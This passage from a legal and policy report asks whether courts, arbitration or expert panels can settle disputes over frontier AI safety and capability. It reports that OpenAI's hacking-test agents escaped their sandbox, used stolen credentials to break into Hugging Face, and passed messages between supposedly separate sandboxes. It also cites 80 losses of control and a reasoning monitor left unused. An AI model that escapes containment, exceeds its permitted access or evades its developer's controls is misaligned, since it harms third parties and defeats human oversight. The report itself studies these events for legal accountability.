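# Can binding third-party adjudication resolve disputes over AI safety and capability?

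## What makes a decision binding, and which AI disputes could be decided this way?

In binding adjudication, an outsider settles a dispute and the law requires the parties to follow the decision. The outsider can be a judge, a private tribunal or a panel of experts. People have long taken technical disputes to such outsiders, over patents, collapsed bridges and the side effects of drugs, and they now take disputes about artificial intelligence to them too. This report is about disputes over what the most capable general-purpose models can do, and whether the companies that train them (frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have made them safe enough.

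One event can raise several such disputes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), an analysis from a legal research institute. People could dispute whether OpenAI had to tell a regulator, whether its controls were good enough for models of that ability, and whether it owes anyone money. A judge could answer the reporting question from the text of a statute and a few undisputed facts. The question about controls is much harder because someone must first decide what standard the controls had to meet.

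### Five ways to bring in an outsider

Litigation takes a dispute to the courts of a state. The claimant does not need the other side's agreement, but does need a court with jurisdiction (the legal power to decide that dispute between those parties). The judgment is binding, and if the loser does not pay, court officers can seize its assets. If the loser defies an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), the judge can fine it and, in some systems, jail the people responsible.

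Arbitration also ends in a binding decision, but the judges are private and get their power from the parties' agreement. Courts in most countries will enforce the award and rarely reopen the merits. Goodwin's *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), a law firm's pitch to AI companies, warns them to put an arbitration clause in their contracts before a dispute arises. Two parties can still agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, but by then one of them usually expects to do better without a tribunal.

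Expert determination is narrower than arbitration. The parties to a contract hand one factual or technical question to a named expert or panel and agree in advance to accept the answer. Buyers and sellers of companies routinely let an accountant set the final price this way. The answer binds the parties as a term of the contract, so if one ignores it, the other can sue for breach. Most countries have separate procedures for enforcing arbitral awards, but these don't cover expert determinations.

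A mediator cannot impose a binding decision. Mediation is assisted negotiation, and either side can walk out. If the parties sign a settlement, it binds them like any other contract.

An auditor examines a company's records, systems or controls and reports on them. The report has legal force only if a statute or contract attaches a consequence to it. For example, a loan agreement may let the bank demand repayment if an auditor refuses to sign off the accounts. Without such a provision, a company can ignore an AI auditor's report, even if the auditor is independent and knows far more about the model than any judge would.

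### What a binding decision needs

A decision that binds needs four things: power over the parties, a standard to apply, a way to find the facts, and enforcement.

National courts have power by law over companies that operate in their territory, arbitrators have power over the parties by contract, and international courts have power only where states have consented. A Californian court can easily exercise power over a developer in San Francisco, but it can do much less about one whose staff, servers and money are all abroad.

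The need for a standard is easy to underrate, and the EU's AI Act shows why. Article 55(1)(c) obliges providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office, the regulator inside the European Commission. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
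- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI considers harm to property the only plausible kind of harm in the Hugging Face attack, but "property" in this setting appears to mean physical objects. The attack broke no objects, so on a literal reading the Act did not require OpenAI to report it.

The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the Code of Practice, a voluntary instrument that OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds companies or courts, although LawAI treats them as the most authoritative reading available until a court rules. This is an ordinary legal problem. A judge would choose between the two readings based on the text and its purpose.

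California's reporting law, SB 53, contains a harder case. When a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI doubts that any developer can make that judgement with confidence, and it is hard to see why a judge would do better. The institute proposes a list of observable events instead, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or its circumvention of its developer's controls. A court could establish most of those from logs and witnesses. (Whether any such list can stay current is a separate problem, which the section on legal standards and changing capabilities takes up.)

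An adjudicator needs access to evidence to establish the facts. A court can order a party to hand it over, and Goodwin cites a recent case in which a court made OpenAI produce a contested training dataset under seal, over the company's objection that the data was competitively sensitive and hard to extract. JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, has written rules for AI disputes under which qualified experts inspect a system in a secure environment. By contrast, SB 53 requires a developer to give California's emergency-services office the date of a reportable incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The law does not let the office demand a technical investigation, and the report alone would not be enough to decide a contested case.

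The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a dispute. It may well decide many AI cases, because a test in which a model fails to break into a network does not show that the model could never do it. Whoever has to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore starts at a disadvantage.

Enforcement is the most familiar requirement and, within one country, usually the easiest to meet. A court with power over a company and its bank accounts can generally make it pay. It is harder to make the company retrain a model or restrict access to one, because a judge would have to supervise the work. In disputes between states, there are no bailiffs to enforce a ruling.

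### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes about AI safety and capability come in four kinds, and they suit different deciders.

Some AI disputes are about what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network with no human help. These are questions of fact, and developers use tests called capability evaluations to answer them. An expert panel with access to the model seems better placed to answer them than a generalist judge.

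Other disputes are about whether the safeguards suffice. Two engineers can agree on every test result and still disagree about this, because one accepts a 1% chance of failure and the other does not. Courts decide such questions when they judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, but they rely on industry custom and past accidents, and frontier AI has little of either.

A third group of disputes concerns the meaning of a written commitment in a contract, a statute or a safety framework (a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards). The dispute over the term "serious incident" is one example. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to the registry from which programmers download packages for the Ruby language, and some of these tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and LawAI suspects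 that legal uncertainty played a part. Existing courts could take on this kind of dispute with the least adjustment, because they already interpret legal wording and can decide whether "property" covers a software registry without running a model.

Finally, the parties may disagree about who has the right to decide. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI says it never meant to release, while the AI Act essentially applies to models on the EU market. An adjudicator would have to settle whether the EU has authority over such a model before asking whether it was safe enough. Disputes between a developer and its own government over who sets the limits on a model's use raise the same kind of question. The answer depends on statutes and constitutions, and technical evidence contributes little.

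Real cases mix these kinds, and claimants pick whichever is easiest to win. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about it (according to the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). A dispute about capability therefore tends to reach the FTC as a dispute about advertising. The technical question remains, since the agency must show either that the claim was false or that the company had no reasonable basis for it, but showing the latter is much easier than measuring a model.

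### One dispute, five pairs of parties

A case depends as much on who is suing whom as on its subject. Suppose a developer's safety framework sets a cyber threshold, under which a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help may be released only to vetted customers. The developer tests a new model, declares it below the threshold and releases it to everyone. Someone else has run different tests and is convinced that the model has crossed the threshold.

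| Parties | Who could bring it | Before whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and company | A business customer whose contract includes the framework | An arbitral tribunal or court, with a named expert for the technical question if the contract provides for one | Damages, or the right to end the contract |
| User and developer | A subscriber who relied on the safety claim and lost by it | A court, or an arbitrator if the terms of service require one | A refund or damages, rarely an injunction |
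| Regulator and developer | The FTC or a state attorney general, over the claim that the model is below the threshold | A court, or the agency's own proceedings | An order to stop making the claim, sometimes penalties |
| Developer and government | The developer, if officials order it to withdraw the model | A national court | The court cancels the order or lets it stand |
| State and state | A state that accuses another of allowing the release in breach of a treaty | An international court or tribunal that both states have accepted | A finding of breach and a duty to make it good |

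Only the contract dispute between two companies is likely to require a direct ruling on whether a model has crossed a specified limit. The subscriber's case will depend largely on reliance and loss, and the regulator's on what the developer told the public. When the developer sues the government, the judge will ask whether the officials had the power to act and some evidence for doing so. On national security, judges often accept the officials' assessment unless it is clearly unsupported. The case between states needs a treaty that sets such a limit, and so far there is none.

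In the EU, by contrast, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, so it would investigate and decide first. The EU courts would then review its decision if the developer challenged it.

The threshold in the example is also the developer's own. Unless a contract or statute incorporates it, the developer can change it the week before release, and a claimant would then be suing over a threshold that no longer applies.

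The five pairs leave out bystanders. A company like Hugging Face can suffer a break-in without being anyone's customer, and bystanders must rely on general liability law or on a statute that lets them sue. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack in September 2026. Such claimants may have trouble showing that they have the right to sue over the harm.

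### Outside review without legal force: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of that lawsuit, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that track what a model can do, both while the company trains it and once it is in use, with an eye to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep it from breaking into other people's systems
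- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports

The accord has had some follow-through. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

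The Accord calls for an outsider to look at safety, but nobody can sue on it, in large part because of its wording. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, compares it with the agreements his team used to negotiate, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He notes that the Accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, he argues, because no one could show that a company had breached a commitment worded that way. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and establish standards.

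The text is a little firmer than this suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing line in which the companies declare themselves "committed to doing this". But an American court enforces a promise when somebody gave something in return for it or reasonably relied on it to their detriment. On the face of the Accord, the government gave nothing in return, and a member of the public would struggle to show reliance on a page of general intentions.

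Even a willing judge would have no standard to apply. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted by Nautilus, notes that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them. The Accord provides more for fact-finding, since an auditor will see the controls from inside, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor's bad report goes no further than a committee of the company's own board, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the pact, which Trump called "morally binding".

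In 2023 a group of AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored the companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The scores varied widely, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Because the scoring could only count what companies had disclosed, some may have lost points for pledges they kept but didn't disclose. An outsider with the power to demand documents could have distinguished those cases from broken pledges.

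One exception to "nobody can sue" is that the FTC can act against a public statement that misleads consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* makes this argument about the 2023 pledges, and the same reasoning applies here. If a company announced that an independent auditor had cleared its controls and no auditor had, the FTC would have a case. But the case would be about a false statement, so a company could avoid it by promising less or saying nothing. The December milestones help a little because an investigator can check whether a company hired an auditor by a given date. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

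Legislation could give the same four layers legal force. The Accord suggests only that it "may make sense" to codify them over time. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has passed laws on validating AI auditors, and that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent third-party evaluation. In the meantime, the Accord's one clear commitment, that the signatories "will" meet regularly to set standards together, may cause them more legal trouble than the rest of the text, because such meetings between competitors invite antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

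## Can a contract let outsiders decide what an AI can do?

The White House Accord lets a company ignore its auditor's findings. A contract can go further by making money depend on an outsider's decision. Microsoft and OpenAI signed such a contract in October 2025. It required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. Six months later, the two companies announced new terms without mentioning the panel, which had never ruled on anything.

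### From a "pre-AGI" licence to an expert panel

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this wording and later versions. In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and Fortune (2024) reported that the licence was supposed to expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and the limit prevented a commercial partner from keeping exclusive rights to AGI, which the nonprofit existed to build.

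OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is adequate for a mission statement but too vague for a contract, because it doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can need, or whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. According to the *Complaint* (2024) that Elon Musk filed against the company, it was up to OpenAI's nonprofit board to decide whether a system counted as AGI for the purposes of the licence. One party to the deal would therefore have decided a question over which the other party could lose its rights.

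In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft apparently agreed on a financial test for AGI. Willison relays a report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end the licence before it had technology capable of earning Microsoft's full return. But because the test covered the *ability* to generate profits, someone would have had to forecast them rather than read them from the accounts.

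It was also a poor measure of capability. A very good advertising system might pass, while a system that could replace most scientists might fail because competitors had pushed prices down.

The expert panel came in on 28 October 2025 as part of a larger bargain, in which Microsoft backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, and the panel would then verify the declaration. The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced attached several consequences to the finding:

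| Term | What AGI would change | Who gains if it comes early |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | The arrangement ends when the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | They end when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that is sooner | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its cloud's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Exclusivity ends | OpenAI |
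| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | They apply only before OpenAI declares AGI | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Nothing, since they run to 2032 either way | Neither |

OpenAI had more to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, although Microsoft, as a large shareholder, would have recovered part of what it lost as a licensee. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but, at least in the announced terms, protected nobody against a late one, because Microsoft could not convene the panel if OpenAI made no declaration.

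The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that the companies published no clear definition of AGI and no criteria for the panel, and did not name its members. They also announced no procedure, so outsiders could not tell whether the experts could test the model themselves, how long they would have, or whether a court could review their answer. Some of these details may have existed in private. OpenAI's (2026) joint statement with Microsoft, published on 27 February 2026, refers to a "contractual definition of AGI" and a process for applying it, and confirms that neither had changed.

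Neither company's chief executive seemed to believe in the test. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two men had no shared definition or timeline for AGI in a joint podcast around the time of the deal. OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, the experts would have had to pick one date in a gradual progression as the arrival of AGI, with billions of dollars depending on their choice.

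### Why the parties removed the question

The February statement came out the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft one through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The rate stays at 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

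The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause has ended. That seems right, at least for the payments, because a finding of AGI cannot stop them if they run to 2030 whatever OpenAI builds.

The companies gave general reasons, such as flexibility, certainty and predictability. The terms suggest a more specific reason, that each side could get most of what it wanted by agreeing on dates and amounts. OpenAI could sell through other clouds without having to prove that it had built AGI, and Microsoft secured payments that no declaration of AGI could end early. Both avoided a dispute over the definition of AGI, and anyone can check whether 2030 has arrived or a payment cap has been reached.

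A panel created by contract has only the power the parties give it, and they can agree to take that power away at any time. People outside the contract may care whether OpenAI has built AGI, but they had no say in whether to keep the panel. The panel's decision also would not have settled much about safety. The October terms required "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models after AGI, but the announcement didn't define those either.

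### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million but was not a party to the contract, sued the company and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. His main claim was that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI openly and for the benefit of humanity. He also asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would put OpenAI's most powerful model at the time outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, which OpenAI was reportedly still developing.

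This was a direct request for a court to rule on what an AI could do. As evidence, the complaint cited GPT-4's exam results (the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate admissions test) and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. That description is awkward for Microsoft, whose rights stop at AGI, though the qualifier "yet still incomplete" helps the company.

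The answer would have depended heavily on the definition. The Charter requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, but the complaint claimed only that GPT-4 was superior on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed a scale with five levels of AGI, and Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* notes that they put ChatGPT and its main rivals on the lowest, "Emerging". GPT-4 might count as a kind of AGI on that scale, but it would very probably fail the Charter's test, because a chatbot that answers one request at a time is hardly "highly autonomous".

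Musk was also not a party to the licence, and by his own account it left the decision to OpenAI's board. A judge who accepted that account would probably have asked only whether the board was acting in good faith, without assessing GPT-4 independently. Musk therefore challenged the board's fitness to decide. Most of the directors had to leave after they fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the replacements with Microsoft's blessing, that they lacked expertise in AI, and that they had every reason to delay a finding. In the complaint's words, AGI, "like 'Tomorrow' in Annie, will always be a day away". He had no proof that the board would behave this way, but any contract of this kind is weaker if the decider has a stake in the answer.

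OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported. The court never decided who was right. Musk withdrew the case on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason, according to Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). He kept the right to file again, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) explains, and he sued in federal court that August.

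The federal complaint repeated the request and extended it to two newer models, GPT-4T and GPT-4o. *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf) reproduces the wording. Musk now asked first for a ruling that the licence was void, and for a ruling on AGI only if the court found the licence valid. By May 2025 the request was no longer among the claims, and none of the 21 counts in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) seeks a declaration of any kind. By then the judge had also permanently dismissed the claim that OpenAI breached an express contract with Musk.

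The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and covered three claims: that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust created by Musk's donations, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. After hearing more than 20 witnesses and deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury unanimously found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its verdict, and the claim against Microsoft failed too.

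The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Filing deadlines could also cause problems in other AI cases. The time limit usually runs from when the claimant learned of the wrong, or should have. Someone who objects early that a company is breaking its safety promises may have little harm to show because the dangerous model does not exist yet, and the deadline may have passed by the time it does.

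Jurors heard little about how dangerous AI might be. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, appeared as an expert witness, but Gonzalez Rogers did not let him tell them that AGI might wipe out humanity. She barred the word "extinction" as prejudicial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. The ruling makes sense in a case about a donor's money, because the size of the danger has no bearing on whether a trust existed. It would be much harder to defend in a case about whether a developer had taken enough care, because the care required depends on how bad the harm could be.

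Musk promised to appeal, but federal courts normally hear an appeal only once the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims are still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of 10 August 2026, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary on the case. In July the judge also appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remains. Musk's company xAI has a separate appeal under way over trade secrets.

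Musk's chances look poor. Whether he sued in time is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A win would give him another chance to argue about the charitable trust, but it would not reopen the question of GPT-4's status.

### How arbitration and expert determination would work

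Most companies that want to keep a technical dispute out of court choose arbitration. Their contract names an institution to run the case, the number of arbitrators and a seat (the place whose courts supervise the proceedings). To start a case, the claimant files a demand. If there are three arbitrators, each side typically picks one and those two choose the chair. The tribunal takes evidence, hears witnesses and issues a written decision, called an award.

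If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. The court can refuse on a few grounds, such as corruption or a ruling on matters the parties never submitted. A factual mistake is generally not one of them, so if a tribunal misjudges what a model can do, its ruling will usually stand. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards on similar terms.

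Expert determination is quicker and suits a single question. The expert typically investigates alone, without a trial-like hearing, and answers within weeks. The contract mainly determines how far a court can review the answer. Many contracts make the answer final unless the expert made an obvious error or answered the wrong question.

Suppose a bank pays extra for an AI model that finds flaws in software. The contract reduces the price if the model finds fewer than 80 of 100 planted flaws in a test that a named laboratory runs on the version the bank uses. An expert could settle a dispute over that in a few days. If the contract instead reduces the price when the model is not "state of the art", the expert must first decide what the phrase means, and the loser will argue that this was a legal question the parties had not asked the expert to decide. "AGI" raises the same problem unless the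 contract replaces it with a test, and the test may then miss what the parties cared about, as the $100 billion figure did.

To work, the clause would also have to specify who may call in the expert, what access the developer must give, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The last point matters because different tests of the same model can give conflicting scores, and the side with the burden of proof then loses.

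### What consumers sign

Ordinary users rarely negotiate contract terms. In the United States, many consumer contracts require arbitration and bar class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of many. The Supreme Court upheld such a ban in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), although California's courts had treated such bans as unfair. EU law restricts these clauses more and allows courts to strike out unfair terms that keep consumers out of court.

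For AI safety, the ban on class actions probably matters more than the arbitrator. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a model with weaker safeguards than its developer advertised has lost very little, so few will start a case. One who wins gets a refund, but the other subscribers get nothing and may never hear of it, and the developer can keep selling the model as before. American lawyers have partly got round this by filing thousands of individual claims at once, which can leave the company with a very large bill for arbitration fees.

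These clauses do not always keep disputes out of court. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports on a suit by ChatGPT users who claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft failed to force the suit into arbitration, but the judge dismissed the users' antitrust claim.

### The arbitration bar's case and its limits

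Lawyers who favour arbitration for AI disputes stress speed, secrecy and expertise. The argument for speed is strong when models change every few months. Goodwin contrasts the average federal civil case, which takes nearly three years, with the months a case should take under the AI rules of JAMS, an arbitration provider, which use a fast-track procedure by default. But that compares an average of real cases with what a set of rules is meant to achieve, and a dispute that requires experts to examine a frontier model could take much longer. Courts can also move faster than average. Musk's federal case went from filing to verdict in 21 months because the judge split off three claims and moved them forward. The verdict still didn't settle the merits, and two companies that had chosen their arbitrators well might have done better.

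Expertise is also an advantage. Arbitrators who understand machine learning would need less teaching than a jury, and a judge would have less reason to worry that a frightening word would sway them. But people who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Many of those who know frontier models best work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. The parties can demand that candidates disclose conflicts of interest and reject those who have them, but each rejection shrinks the pool.

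Developers have good reason to want secrecy, which protects training data and algorithms from competitors, but it also hides findings that other people may need. If a tribunal concludes that a model can break into well-defended networks, the customer who brought the case learns this, while hospitals and banks using the same model may not. The parties could agree to publish the award or send it to a regulator, but a developer that has just lost would be unlikely to agree. Musk's trial, by contrast, made public years of OpenAI's internal records, most of which an arbitration would have kept private. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches on AI in litigation, told Piedmont Exedra that although OpenAI won, "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" is now permanently on record.

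Arbitrators have no power over people who never agreed to arbitrate. If they order one developer to adopt a safeguard, they cannot order a rival outside the agreement to do the same, and their award does not stop a regulator from reaching the opposite conclusion. Hugging Face could not have taken OpenAI to arbitration over the July attack unless the two companies had a contract that provided for arbitrating such a dispute, or OpenAI agreed to arbitrate afterwards.

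An award also sets no precedent. Courts develop standards by publishing reasons that later judges follow or distinguish, which is how "reasonable care" came to mean something definite for surgeons and car makers. If ten tribunals decide in private whether ten AI models were safe enough, the eleventh has no earlier reasoning to build on. The developer may have been a party to all ten cases and so know which arguments worked and which arbitrators accepted them, while its next customer will know only what is in the contract.

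## Can a court order a developer to build AI more safely?

A court, unlike an arbitrator, can judge a company that never agreed to be judged, and it can order that company to change how it works. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face and asked for an order making the company test its models more safely. Two suits by nonprofits were already before the same court. One concerns the attack, and the other asks for a freeze on more capable models at five companies.

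### What OpenAI knew before the attack

KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The environment was a sandbox, a set of computers that should have had no connection to the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. Over about two and a half days, they took more than 17,000 actions, ran code on the company's servers and copied some of its private software.

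The days and weeks before the attack matter more in court than the hacking technique, because they bear on whether OpenAI should have seen it coming. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has put together a timeline, largely from the company's own disclosures:

- From 12 May, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes left each other messages on an improvised board.
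- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- The attack followed within days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

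OpenAI also has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The timeline supports that claim, at least for the escape. OpenAI could reply that crashing an internal server is very different from attacking a stranger, but it knew it had asked the agents to hack.

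Fifteen other state attorneys general had reacted sooner. In a letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could test them responsibly. The letter was only a demand, so OpenAI could continue testing without violating a legal order.

### California's two claims

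Bonta's first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its testing was and let its agents into other people's systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight. A judge can compare that promise with the logs, so deception is probably the easiest part of the case to prove. But, as in an FTC case, OpenAI could comply with an order against deception by promising less.

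The other claim is public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California must show that the harm is substantial and outweighs the social value of the conduct. Bonta argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This claim could support orders about the testing itself, but it is harder to win. The attack hit Hugging Face and a few other services, so Bonta has to rely heavily on the potential harm to everyone else.

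California courts have interpreted nuisance law very broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and made them pay towards removing it from older homes. But the lead was already in those homes, while much of the harm Bonta describes has yet to happen.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) and OpenAI Group PBC (the company) as defendants.

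The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control is one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000, a small sum for a company of this size. If each of the 17,000 actions counts as a violation, it would be about $85 million. Penalties for misleading statements could be even larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted each deceptive communication separately.

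Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", all of which are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported. International Business Times UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They still help him show a pattern, but a developer that sees its own count quoted in a lawsuit may look less hard for further incidents.

Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to International Business Times UK. The office now complains that the company has not answered "detailed questions" about the attacks, so the full extent of the problem is unknown. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the lawsuit gives Bonta a stronger tool than the subpoena, because a judge can order the company to answer and punish it for refusing, in serious cases by treating disputed facts as proved.

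OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The point has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a famous American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's argument is stronger as an objection to the remedy, since an order against OpenAI alone would slow it down and leave its rivals free to run the same tests.

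### Suits by people the attack did not hit

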